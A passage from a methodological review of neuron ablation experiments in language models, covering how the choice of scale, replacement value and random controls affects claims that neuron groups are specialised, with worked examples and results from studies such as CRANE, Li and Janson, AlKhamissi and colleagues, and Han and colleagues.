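Reading down the columns avoids these problems, because each column has only one test and one starting score. The Vietnamese score fell by 14.9 points when the Vietnamese neurons were turned off, 9.1 when the English neurons were and 3.8 when the Chinese neurons were. This is evidence that the Vietnamese neurons matter more for this test than the others do. Turning off the English neurons lowered the English score by only 0.3 points more than turning off the Vietnamese neurons did, which could easily be chance.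 Turning off the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score less than turning off either of CRANE's other groups, and only about half as much as turning off random neurons.

Le and Li also ablated the same neurons in the chat version of the model, without selecting them again. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese reading score by 12.0 points. Ablating the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 7.0 points and the English score by only 3.1, so in this version it harmed Vietnamese more than English even in raw points.

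The Vietnamese result was not confirmed when another language model graded free-form answers from 1 to 10. In the chat model, turning off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade by 2.1, while turning off the English neurons lowered it by 3.8. Le and Li treat these grades only as supporting evidence because the grades vary so much. The evidence that the Vietnamese neurons are selective therefore comes from a single reading test, although both versions of the model show the effect on that test.

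### How the scale changes the comparison

The CRANE example illustrates a general problem with comparing drops. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A selectivity contrast is an interaction because it measures how much the effect of ablation depends on the kind of example. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that many interactions can disappear or reverse when the researcher changes the scale.

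Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain this with a car journey of 100 km. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. So the benefit of driving 10 km/h faster depends on the starting speed if we measure time, but not if we measure speed.

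Loftus wrote about memory experiments in psychology. Suppose people recall fewer words after a delay, and recall falls further in one condition than in another. Equal losses of information from memory can produce these unequal drops if the curve relating information to the probability of a correct answer isn't a straight line. The experimenter measures that probability, not the information itself, so the larger drop doesn't by itself show that people forget faster in that condition.

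The same applies to a language model's accuracy. Suppose the model has to choose between two options, and let the margin be the correct option's logit minus the other's. The model is right when the margin is positive. An ablation that reduces every margin by the same amount will change few answers on an easy task, where most margins are large, and many on a harder task, where more margins are close to zero. Accuracy would then fall further on the harder task, even though the ablation reduced the margins equally on both.

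One way to allow for this is to measure accuracy in log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Equal shifts in the margins produce equal changes in log-odds if the margins follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. Here are two invented ablations that both lower off-target accuracy from 98% to 95%:

| Examples | Intact | Ablated | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
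|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target, both ablations | 98% | 95% | 3 | 0.95 |
| Target, first ablation | 70% | 47.5% | 22.5 | 0.95 |
| Target, second ablation | 70% | 55% | 15 | 0.65 |

When damage is measured in log-odds, the 19.5-point contrast in the first case disappears. The 12-point contrast in the second changes sign, so the ablation appears to harm the off-target examples more than the target examples.

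Log-odds are not always the right scale either, because they treat 0% as the lowest possible score, even though a model that guesses among four options gets about 25%. Ablating the CRANE neurons for English lowers the log-odds by 0.46 for English and 0.42 for Vietnamese, so the damage to English is still slightly larger on this scale. Whether those neurons look selective for English or for Vietnamese depends on the choice of scale, which the data can't settle.

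Floor and ceiling effects are extreme cases of the same problem. If the intact model scores 30% on four-option target questions, losing the ability completely will lower its score by only about 5 points, to chance. A model with large margins on almost every question may still score 99% after an ablation that halves those margins.

Changes in perplexity have a similar weakness. A rise from 10 to 20 is half as large as a rise from 40 to 60, but it corresponds to a larger increase in loss (0.69 nats compared with 0.41). A damage matrix of raw perplexity changes will therefore tend to have its largest values for text that the intact model already predicted poorly.

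### Contrasts that survive any rescaling

Some contrasts don't depend on the scale. Loftus's rule is that an interaction is safe if it involves a crossover, which means that the order of the scores reverses. For an ablation that lowers the target score, this leaves two safe patterns:

- The off-target score doesn't fall.
- Both scores fall, but the target score starts at least as high as the off-target score and ends at least as low, with a difference at one end or both.

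Group A's result fits the second pattern. Target accuracy fell from 95% to 65%, and off-target accuracy fell from 90% to 89%. The off-target drop lies entirely within the range of the target drop, so the target drop is larger on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. By contrast, the invented target score that fell from 70% to 55% started far below the off-target score, so whether the damage looks selective depends on the scale.

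The second pattern is reliable only if the same scale suits both kinds of example, which is doubtful when they come from different tests, such as an exam and a reading test. The first pattern doesn't need this assumption, because whether a score rises or falls doesn't depend on which sensible scale is used. But the off-target drop is an estimate, so the researcher also has to show that it is close enough to zero to ignore.

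Comparing two ablations on the same test is also safe. If a score falls to 22% with one group off and to 28% with another off, the first ablation did more harm under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of removable interactions 33 years after Loftus's paper.

### Task difficulty and double dissociation

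Neuropsychologists faced this problem when they tried to infer what parts of the brain do from the effects of injuries. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed the finding that damage to the temporal lobes makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. He argued that even if the same patients could still tell things apart by touch, this wouldn't be enough to show that the temporal lobes were specialised for sight (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). The lobes might serve both abilities, with sight more vulnerable to damage.

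Teuber's solution was to look for a second injury with the opposite effect. In a double dissociation, one patient is impaired on task 2 but not task 1, and another, with damage elsewhere, is impaired on task 1 but not task 2. If task 2 were simply harder, we wouldn't expect any injury to spare it while impairing task 1.

The cases of two patients known as HM and KF show why this was useful. After surgery, HM could repeat a short list of digits but could not form new long-term memories. At the time, the standard theory was that information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, which would explain HM's condition. KF, by contrast, could often recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. This should have been impossible under the theory, and psychologists began to favour models with a separate route to long-term memory.

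A weaker version of the pattern is not enough. It is tempting to claim a double dissociation whenever one ablation harms task 1 more than task 2 and another does the reverse. But different amounts of damage to one shared system can produce that result, as in this invented example:

| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 95% |
| Light damage | 95% | 70% |
| Heavy damage | 20% | 45% |

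Light damage lowers the score on task 2 by 25 points and on task 1 by 3. Heavy damage lowers the score on task 1 by 78 points and on task 2 by 50. This could happen simply because task 1 withstands light damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily. Davies follows the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in calling this a resource artefact.

In the table, heavy damage gives the worse score on both tasks, so a single system with more or less damage explains all the scores. A convincing double dissociation rules this out because each ablation gives the worse score of the two on its own task. In a damage matrix, this means comparing scores down each column. This also avoids the problem of scale, because each comparison uses only one test.

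CRANE's English and Vietnamese neurons almost meet this standard. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons gave a Vietnamese score 5.8 points lower than ablating the English neurons did. But on the English exam, the two ablations differed by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

### Double dissociation without modules

Researchers have produced double dissociations in artificial networks that have no separate module for each task, although some psychologists had treated this pattern as nearly conclusive evidence of such modules in the mind. In the best-known example, from *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that had learned to read 40 words.

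As Bullinaria (2005) describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, this network turned a word's spelling into active features that represented its meaning, and then turned the meaning into sounds. "Clean-up" units helped correct errors in the meaning. Concrete words had more active features than abstract words and relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections from spelling. Cutting those direct connections mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

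Real patients show the same two patterns. One patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Both kinds of word used the whole network, to different degrees, but someone who knew only the network's test scores might have inferred a separate module for each kind.

Bullinaria and Nick Chater had argued in the same year that many apparent double dissociations came from using networks that were too small. In a small network, one connection can contribute so much to an output that removing it changes the answer. Random damage then produces dissociations in either direction, depending on which connections it hits. When they used larger networks, in which each part contributed only a little, the double dissociations faded. Only a one-way effect remained, in which damage impaired performance on exceptions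 more than on words that follow a regular pattern.

Bullinaria doesn't see Plaut's result as a counterexample, because the two sets of connections did have different roles. On this view, the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them modules. Bullinaria later found a case that contradicted the earlier conclusion. A large, fully distributed network learned regular items and exceptions, with the exceptions appearing about 30 times as often in training. Removing units or connections in carefully chosen amounts then produced a double dissociation. This required a precise balance between the items' regularity and their frequency.

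Effects seen in small networks can still occur in large language models, depending on how much each part contributes to a particular answer. Shilov and colleagues found that six neurons could make a large difference to whether Llama-3.1-8B chose a word beginning with a vowel.

Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett argue that the apparent double dissociations in a network with only one mechanism are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 random groups of neurons that harm two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the drops has a standard deviation of 3 points. The most extreme group in each direction will have a difference of about 10 points, and those two groups, presented alone, would look like a double dissociation.

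A dissociation can also depend on the training data. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tried to repeat an earlier study of a network that named animals and artefacts. In that study, cutting connections had impaired both categories about equally. When they trained the network on different items and cut connections in the same way, it had more trouble with artefacts than animals.

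### What a double dissociation still supports

A double dissociation is evidence that two groups of neurons contribute differently to two tasks. If ablating the first group harms one task more than ablating the second does, and the reverse is true for the other task, the explanation can't be that one task is harder or that one ablation did more damage to a single shared resource. This doesn't show that each task has its own system. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite pattern. Both foods go through the same digestive system, and only a few late chemical steps differ.

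This is less of a problem for an ablation test than it was for theories of the mind. The researcher wants to know about the neurons in the group, which may be like those few chemical steps. A claim that 40 neurons are specialised for agreement can be true even if agreement and every other point of grammar share the rest of the model.

Chater's other examples are harder to dismiss. Someone who injures a hand may be unable to write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the other hand. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but may be unable to pick fruit. People normally use their hands and legs for both tasks, but each task has a substitute for only one of them, which produces the double dissociation. Language models can also compensate for damage. McGrath and colleagues found that a later attention layer made up for the loss of an earlier one. A group of neurons may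 therefore serve two tasks in the intact model but look specialised for one of them because only the other has a backup.

Davies argues that neuropsychologists use double dissociation like other scientific evidence, to decide which of several explanations is best, and never needed it to be a proof. In Plaut's network, the direct connections from spelling mattered more for abstract words than the clean-up connections did, and the double dissociation was good evidence of that. A researcher would have gone wrong only by concluding that the direct connections were a module for abstract words.

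## How neurons are switched off, and what to compare them with

Every measured drop in performance depends partly on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Any replacement removes what the activation carried about the current input, and the new value may also pass false information to later layers. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows that the model needed the neuron.

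### Four ways to replace an activation

| Method | What replaces the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average activation over some set of texts |
| Resample ablation | The neuron's activation on another text, picked at random |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss |

None of these values depends on the current input, so all four methods delete the same information. They differ in how much spoofing they add.

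Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. It fixes the activation at

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \text{mean loss with the activation held at } a$$

and finds $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Li and Janson prove that no other method that deletes all the information can do less damage. A random replacement is a lottery among constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses that those constants would give, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Whatever damage another method does beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore be spoofing.

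### A neuron that is far from zero

Suppose a hypothetical neuron helps a model choose between "is" and "are". Its activation is 5 after a singular subject, 7 after a plural one and 2 on all other text. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 2 × (activation − 6), which is −2 for singular subjects and +2 for plural ones, so the right verb gets a probability of 0.88 in both cases.

Sentences that need one of these verbs are the target examples. They make up 10% of the text, and half of them are plural. On other text the neuron carries no information, but the later layers work best when its activation is 2, and any other value raises the loss by 0.01 × (value − 2)² nats.

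| Replacement | Value | Rise in target loss (nats) | Rise in off-target loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.87 | 0.04 |
| Mean over all text | 2.4 | 3.47 | 0.00 |
| Mean over target examples | 6 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Resample from all text | 2, 5 or 7 | 3.59 | 0.02 |
| Resample from target examples | 5 or 7 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Optimal for target examples | 6 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

In every row the model has lost the same information and picks the right verb half the time. Losing the subject's number raises the loss by 0.57 nats. Zero ablation raises it ten times as much because 0 is not a neutral value for this neuron. It pushes the difference in logits to −12, so the model gives "is" a probability close to 1, even on the half of the sentences where that is the wrong verb.

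### How each method can inflate or hide a target drop

Zero ablation inflated the target drop in this example, but it can also hide one. If a neuron is inactive on Chinese text and active on all other text, setting it to zero changes nothing on Chinese text, even if the model uses that inactivity to identify the language.

The result of mean ablation depends on which texts the researcher averages over. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on Chinese text and 0 on English text, in a collection that is 1% Chinese and 99% English. Its mean over the Chinese texts is 10. Fixing the neuron at 10 has no effect on Chinese text but adds a strong false signal of Chinese to English text, so the neuron would seem to serve English. Its mean over all the texts is 0.1, and fixing it at that value removes the signal from Chinese text and hardly affects English.

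Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over the target examples therefore tests whether the model needs the differences in activation between those examples, such as the difference between 5 and 7 for the verb neuron. Using the mean over all text also tests whether the model needs the neuron's usual level on those examples. Li and Janson average over the inputs of the task they are studying, which suits the first question. The mean over all text is better for a neuron that may mark a whole language or subject, although for the verb neuron it mostly measured spoofing.

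Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with one it took on a different text. The new value is therefore realistic, but it may be inconsistent with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original text. When the replacement values come from the target examples, some draws happen to encode the right answer. Results vary a lot from draw to draw. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 other prompts for each ablation and warn that the method needs a reasonably large sample.

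Optimal ablation can understate a drop if one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of the subjects were plural, a constant close to 7 would give the right verb 90% of the time, even though the model would no longer be tracking the subject. For a group of 40 neurons, the method fits 40 constants, which could overfit a small sample. The researcher should therefore fit them on some examples and score the model on others.

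Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which replaces a neuron's value with its value on a matched sentence, such as the one with "key" in place of "keys". This avoids unnatural values. Patching the verb neuron would make it give the wrong verb every time and raise the target loss by 2.00 nats. However, patching is not strictly an ablation, because the new value carries false information about the subject. Most texts also have no natural matching sentence to take a value from.

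### How much the method matters in real models

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". They ablated each attention head and each feed-forward block in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from a typical mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from a typical zero ablation.

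The choice of ablation method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson ranked components by the damage from replacing each one's activation with its value on the same sentence with different names, a method similar to patching. They compared this ranking with the one from each ablation method, and the rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

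In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated random halves of the attention neurons in several models. These neurons are entries in the output of attention heads, not feed-forward neurons. Without ablation, Mistral-7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.3% when they set each ablated neuron to its most common value, 49.7% when they used its mean and 48.0% when they used zero. It fell further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%, when they used activations taken from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text.

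Setting activations to zero and setting them to their mean gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred near zero, though a minority do not. Zeroing may therefore be fairly harmless for a typical neuron but very harmful for a few, and those few could determine the result if they are in the tested group.

### Language units and the outlier objection

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked first for units specialised for language, and also tested units for reasoning and theory of mind. To find the language units, they showed each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve non-words, a contrast that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They counted each entry of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the units by a t-statistic, which is the difference between a unit's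 average activation on sentences and on non-words, divided by the standard error of that difference.

They ablated the top units in ten models and tested the models on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a set of broader language tasks. For comparison, they ablated three random sets of units of the same size in each model. The table gives the drop in score, in points, averaged over the three benchmarks.

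| Units ablated | Language units, ten models | Random units, ten models | Language units, Gemma-2B | Language units, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 | 26.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 | 31.1 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 | 31.5 | 21.2 |

At the smallest dose, AlKhamissi and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8 for ablating language units, a drop in scores of about 0.8 standard deviations, and 0.1 for ablating random ones. With language units ablated (1% of all its units), Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", whereas with random units ablated it still finished the sentence correctly.

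The models clearly needed these units, but all three benchmarks test language, so they can't show that the models needed the units only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty: a text model receives every task in words, so it fails at everything once it can't understand sentences. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic or work out what others believe.

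A few tasks use almost no words, such as the sums written in symbols and the copying of random tokens used by Hanna and colleagues. Scores on such tasks after the same ablations would give at least a rough measure of the off-target drop. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the language units were less active on equations and computer code than on sentences, but that is only an activation preference.

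Hanna and colleagues also object to the ablation itself, which they describe as zeroing. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just storing these outliers with less precision severely degrades performance. They argue that choosing units by differences in activation is likely to pick up outliers, and that zeroing those would severely impair the model whether or not they had anything to do with language.

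The first half of this argument needs some care, because a t-statistic doesn't depend on scale. Suppose one unit averages 100 on sentences and 98 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 3, and another averages 1.00 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Both have a t-statistic of 7.3, so the size of a unit's activations doesn't affect whether it is selected. If both are selected, zeroing the first removes a value of 100 on sentences, of which only 2 reflects the difference between sentences and non-words. Zeroing is also harsher in the residual stream than in a feed-forward block, because it erases everything earlier layers have added to that entry.

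The random controls don't rule out the objection, because outliers are rare. If Llama-3.1-8B had 32 of them, one for each layer, a random 0.125% of its units would include at least one only about 4% of the time. A random 1% would include one 28% of the time, so at least one of three random sets would probably include an outlier. Something like this may have happened in Gemma-2B. Ablating a random 0.5% of its units lowered its score by 0.8 points, but ablating a random 1% lowered it by 9.5, on average over three sets. If two of the 1% sets lowered the score by about a point each, the third lowered it by about 26, nearly as much as ablating the language units did.

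Hanna and colleagues argue for the outlier explanation but did not test it with a new ablation, so the question is open. A researcher could test it by repeating the ablations with each unit set to its mean instead of zero, or by leaving the largest units out of the selected group. If the scores still fell far more than when random units are ablated, outliers would not explain the drop.

### Matching random controls

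The random control usually has the same number of neurons as the tested group, but this is a weak match if the group differs from typical neurons in other ways. For instance, AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random units from the whole model, whereas the language units cluster in certain layers. Switching off neurons does more damage in some layers than in others, so a better control has as many neurons in each layer as the tested group.

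The control should also match the size of the change that ablation makes. A feed-forward neuron with activation $a$ adds $a$ times its output weights $w$ to the residual stream. Replacing $a$ with $r$ therefore moves the residual stream by a distance of

$$|a - r| \times \lVert w \rVert$$

The researcher can average this distance over many texts for every neuron in a layer, sort the neurons into bins by their averages, and replace each selected neuron with a random one from the same bin. If an extreme outlier has no match, it is best to report the group's result both with and without that neuron.

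Matching by size matters because the neurons with the largest activations are sometimes vital to everything the model does. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked the neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that describes images, by activation size alone. Ablating five feed-forward neurons in its language model raised perplexity from at most 3.3 to more than 7,000 for all ten kinds of object in the pictures, and the model stopped producing text. A similar model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons.

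Size had a milder but measurable effect in a study of OpenCoder-1.5B, a programming model. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) looked for the neurons that respond to particular Python constructs, such as the for loop. For each construct, Wilam zeroed the 5% of feed-forward neurons that responded most strongly, then measured the loss at places where the construct's grammar fixes the next token.

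Wilam selected neurons for each construct by comparing each neuron's response with its usual variation at similar places in a program. For a typical construct, ablating the selected neurons raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than ablating random ones. This difference rose to 0.73 nats when a single standard was used for all places, which also let in neurons that respond strongly only because of the position in the program. Wilam explains that "ablation rewards size", so the less careful selection scored higher on this measure.

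### How many random sets to draw

With only a few random sets, even a very important group can't stand out clearly. If $m$ random sets are drawn and $b$ of them do at least as much damage as the tested group, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If the tested group were another random set, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m+1$ sets, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$. With three random sets, the p-value can't be below 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

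Testing several groups requires more random sets. Wilam tested 16 constructs and drew 320 random sets for each, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/321, or 0.003. The Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest of 16 p-values by 16. That gives 0.0498, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 200 random sets, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 0.08, so no individual construct could have passed.

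At the last checkpoint of pretraining, 8 of the 16 groups did more damage than any of their 320 random sets, and all 8 passed the Holm correction. At the first checkpoint, only 2 did.

Wilam also found that the damage from random sets had a long tail, because a few sets contained neurons that the model depends on heavily. Each random set held 5% of all the neurons, so any one vital neuron would appear in about 16 of the 320 sets. To rank above every random set, a group has to do more damage than the sets that contain such a neuron.

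A long tail makes the mean and standard deviation of the random sets misleading. If 97 of 100 random sets raise the loss by 0.05 nats and the other 3 raise it by 4, the mean is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.67. A tested group that raises the loss by 1 nat then looks unremarkable, at only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, but it does more damage than 97 of the 100 sets (p = 0.04). A researcher who drew only three sets would miss the tail 91% of the time and conclude that random ablation is always harmless.

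A group may not be specialised even if ablating it does more damage than ablating any of the random sets. Many of the neurons that Wilam selected for the for loop also belonged to the groups for other constructs, so ablating them may damage the model's handling of Python in general. To check this, one would have to measure the loss on other code.

### Dose-response curves

When researchers test only one group size, a slightly larger or smaller group could lead to the opposite conclusion. They can avoid this by plotting a dose-response curve, which shows the target drop and the off-target drop as they ablate more neurons from the top of the ranking, with random sets of each size for comparison.

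In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) compared masking selected neurons with masking random ones in Llama-3.2-3B. They selected the neurons that were most active while the model rated how toxic or how positive a text was. Masking the top 10 neurons in each layer made the model's ratings agree less with human ratings but hardly changed its accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions. Masking 10 random neurons in each layer had little effect on either score. When 30 or more neurons per layer were masked, accuracy on ARC fell substantially, whether the neurons were selected or random.

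Whether neurons appear specialised can depend on how many are switched off. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found selective damage with 10 neurons per layer, which suggests specialisation, but general damage with 50. They used 10 for the rest of their work because of this selectivity. Since they chose that size after seeing the scores, the selectivity at 10 may be somewhat exaggerated.

The shape of the curve also helps show whether the damage comes from a few units or many. In the language-unit experiments, Gemma-2B lost 24.3 points at the smallest dose and only 7.2 more as the dose rose eightfold. A few vital units at the top of the ranking would produce this pattern, although the scores also had less room left to fall. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.6 points at the smallest dose and 21.2 at the largest, which suggests that many units each contributed a little. The outlier explanation therefore seems more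 plausible for Gemma-2B than for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Controls matched on overall damage

The test of the grammar neurons in Llama-3-8B needed a control group that lowers the overall score as much as the grammar neurons do when switched off. A researcher can build one by adding neurons to the random set until the overall drops match, then compare how much the score on the target examples falls when each group is switched off.

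Ablating group A, the agreement neurons in the invented example, lowered accuracy by 3.9 points overall and by 30 on agreement. It might take 600 random neurons to lower overall accuracy by the same amount. If ablating those 600 lowers agreement accuracy by 4 points, group A is clearly selective. If it lowers agreement accuracy by 25 points, agreement is easy to disrupt, and that explains most of group A's effect. Both ablations are scored on the same agreement pairs, so the comparison doesn't depend on the scale of the score. Ablating group B lowered accuracy by 30.9 points overall and by 30 on agreement, and ablating a random set with the same overall effect would probably lower agreement accuracy about as much.

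When target examples are a large part of the test set, the group's effect on them inflates the overall drop, so a random set matched on that drop will be too destructive. Matching the sets on the damage they do to non-target examples is then better.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* shows that two ablations of equal size can have very different effects. When the researchers zeroed 1% of the parameters in a core that Qwen2.5-7B uses for all languages, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model still worked after they zeroed an equal share of the parameters specific to one language.

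A model that guessed evenly among all of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model did far worse, so it must have been confidently wrong, and lost information alone can't account for the damage. The study also included random ablations, but a random ablation would have to raise the loss by 13.2 nats to do as much overall damage as ablating the core.

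### Redundancy and self-repair

The methods so far mostly guard against calling a group specialised when it isn't. Ablation can also miss a group that does specialised work, because other parts of the model take over that work when the group is switched off.

Neurons are redundant when others in the model already do the same job. Suppose two groups of 20 neurons both signal whether a subject is plural, and either group is enough for the model to get agreement right. Ablating one group lowers agreement accuracy by 1 point, and ablating both lowers it by 30. A researcher who tested each group separately would wrongly dismiss both. In a dose-response curve, this redundancy shows up as a flat stretch followed by a steep fall in the target score.

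In self-repair, other parts of the model change their behaviour in response to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found this Hydra effect by comparing two measures of each layer's importance: how much the layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's preferred next token, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. Without self-repair, it should have fallen by at least that much, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

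In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more to the measured logit. Many later feed-forward blocks, which had been lowering that logit, lowered it less. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which would have exposed it to missing parts during training. The compensation was usually incomplete, and these experiments ablated whole layers, so ablating small groups of neurons may not trigger it to the same degree.

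Self-repair can hide most of a group's effect. Suppose a group adds 2.0 to the logit margin of the right verb over the wrong one, and the rest of the model adds 1.0. Without self-repair, ablating the group would cut the margin from 3.0 to 1.0 and raise the loss by 0.26 nats. If later layers compensate, raising the rest of the model's contribution from 1.0 to 2.4, the margin falls only to 2.4 and the loss rises by 0.04 nats, which a noisy test could easily miss.

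To check for self-repair, a researcher can hold the later layers at the activations they had in the intact model, so that they can't respond to the ablation. If the right verb's logit then falls much further than it did under ablation alone, the group was contributing and other parts were compensating for its loss. This shows what the group does in the intact model, but not whether the group is necessary. Even a group that normally produces the whole effect is unnecessary if other parts can fully replace it.

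To test for redundancy, the researcher can ablate the group together with its suspected backups. Removing more neurons makes general damage more likely, so this larger ablation needs off-target scores and a new random control of the same size.

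## What the tests have found in language models

When researchers score target and off-target examples separately, they find the clearest specialisation for whole languages and for computer code. There is also good evidence that models use separate groups of neurons for different kinds of reasoning, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. For academic subjects, cultures and types of language disorder, the evidence is weaker than the published conclusions suggest.

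### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on their 46 tasks. Each task consisted of pairs of almost identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, a group of 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They tested each group only on the other 45 tasks, so fitting quirks of its own task would not improve a group's score.

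The table compares the drops in accuracy within and across domains, in points, with the average drop over all 45 other tasks, which was recalculated from the numbers of tasks.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks in the domain | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop averaged over all 45 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 15.3 |
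| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

There are 580 pairs of tasks within a domain, with an average drop of 25.9 points, and 1,490 across domains, with an average of 2.5. A single average over all 2,070 pairs would have been

$$\frac{580 \times 25.9 + 1490 \times 2.5}{2070} = 9.1 \text{ points}$$

Neurons whose ablation moderately harmed every task could produce the same figure. The single average would also have ranked the groups badly. It places the language neurons below the physical-reasoning neurons and barely above the social ones, although ablating the language neurons does more damage in their own domain than ablating either of the other groups does in its own. Their average is low because only 7 of the 45 other tasks test language. With 20 language tasks and 8 formal ones, the same drops would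 have averaged 8.9 points instead of 3.6.

The small effect of the language neurons on reasoning is informative because the models received most of the reasoning tasks in words, including all the physical and social ones. (The rest used digits, logical symbols or computer code.) AlKhamissi and colleagues had no such off-target test for their language units. The small effect also shows that "language" is a broad name for these neurons. If they were needed to understand sentences at all, ablating them should have harmed reasoning much more. Six of the eight language tasks test grammar, and the other two test forming the plurals of invented words and naming the category of a list of things.

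### How firm the four domains are

Han and colleagues used activation patching, with values from the other prompt of each pair, so the ablation also pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They repeated the test on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two other replacements. Each cell gives the drop within the domain and then the drop elsewhere, in points:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Value from the other prompt | Mean | Zero |
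|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons remain selective with every method, but the drops are much smaller without the misleading values. Mean ablation of the physical-reasoning neurons lowers the model's score in their own domain by 1.8 points. The large headline figures are therefore mostly evidence that these neurons can carry a wrong answer into the output, and much weaker evidence that the model needs them.

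The results also depend on how many neurons are ablated. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 elsewhere, while ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The larger group looks less selective by the ratio of the two drops, which shrank from 12.9 to 2.6, but more selective by the difference between them, which grew from 13.8 points to 26.4.

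Han and colleagues did not ablate random neurons as a control, but the groups from other domains are arguably a better control, since they contain the same number of neurons and each has a large effect on some task. Ablating other domains' neurons lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on language tasks, 1.9 on formal reasoning, 4.2 on physical reasoning and 3.7 on social reasoning. The study kept only pairs that the model had first answered correctly, which tends to exaggerate drops, but this is less of a concern because these drops were small despite the same filter.

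Ablating the social-reasoning neurons did not have statistically significantly different effects on different tasks (p = 0.074), and its effect on social tasks was not significantly different from that of ablating other neurons (p = 0.146).

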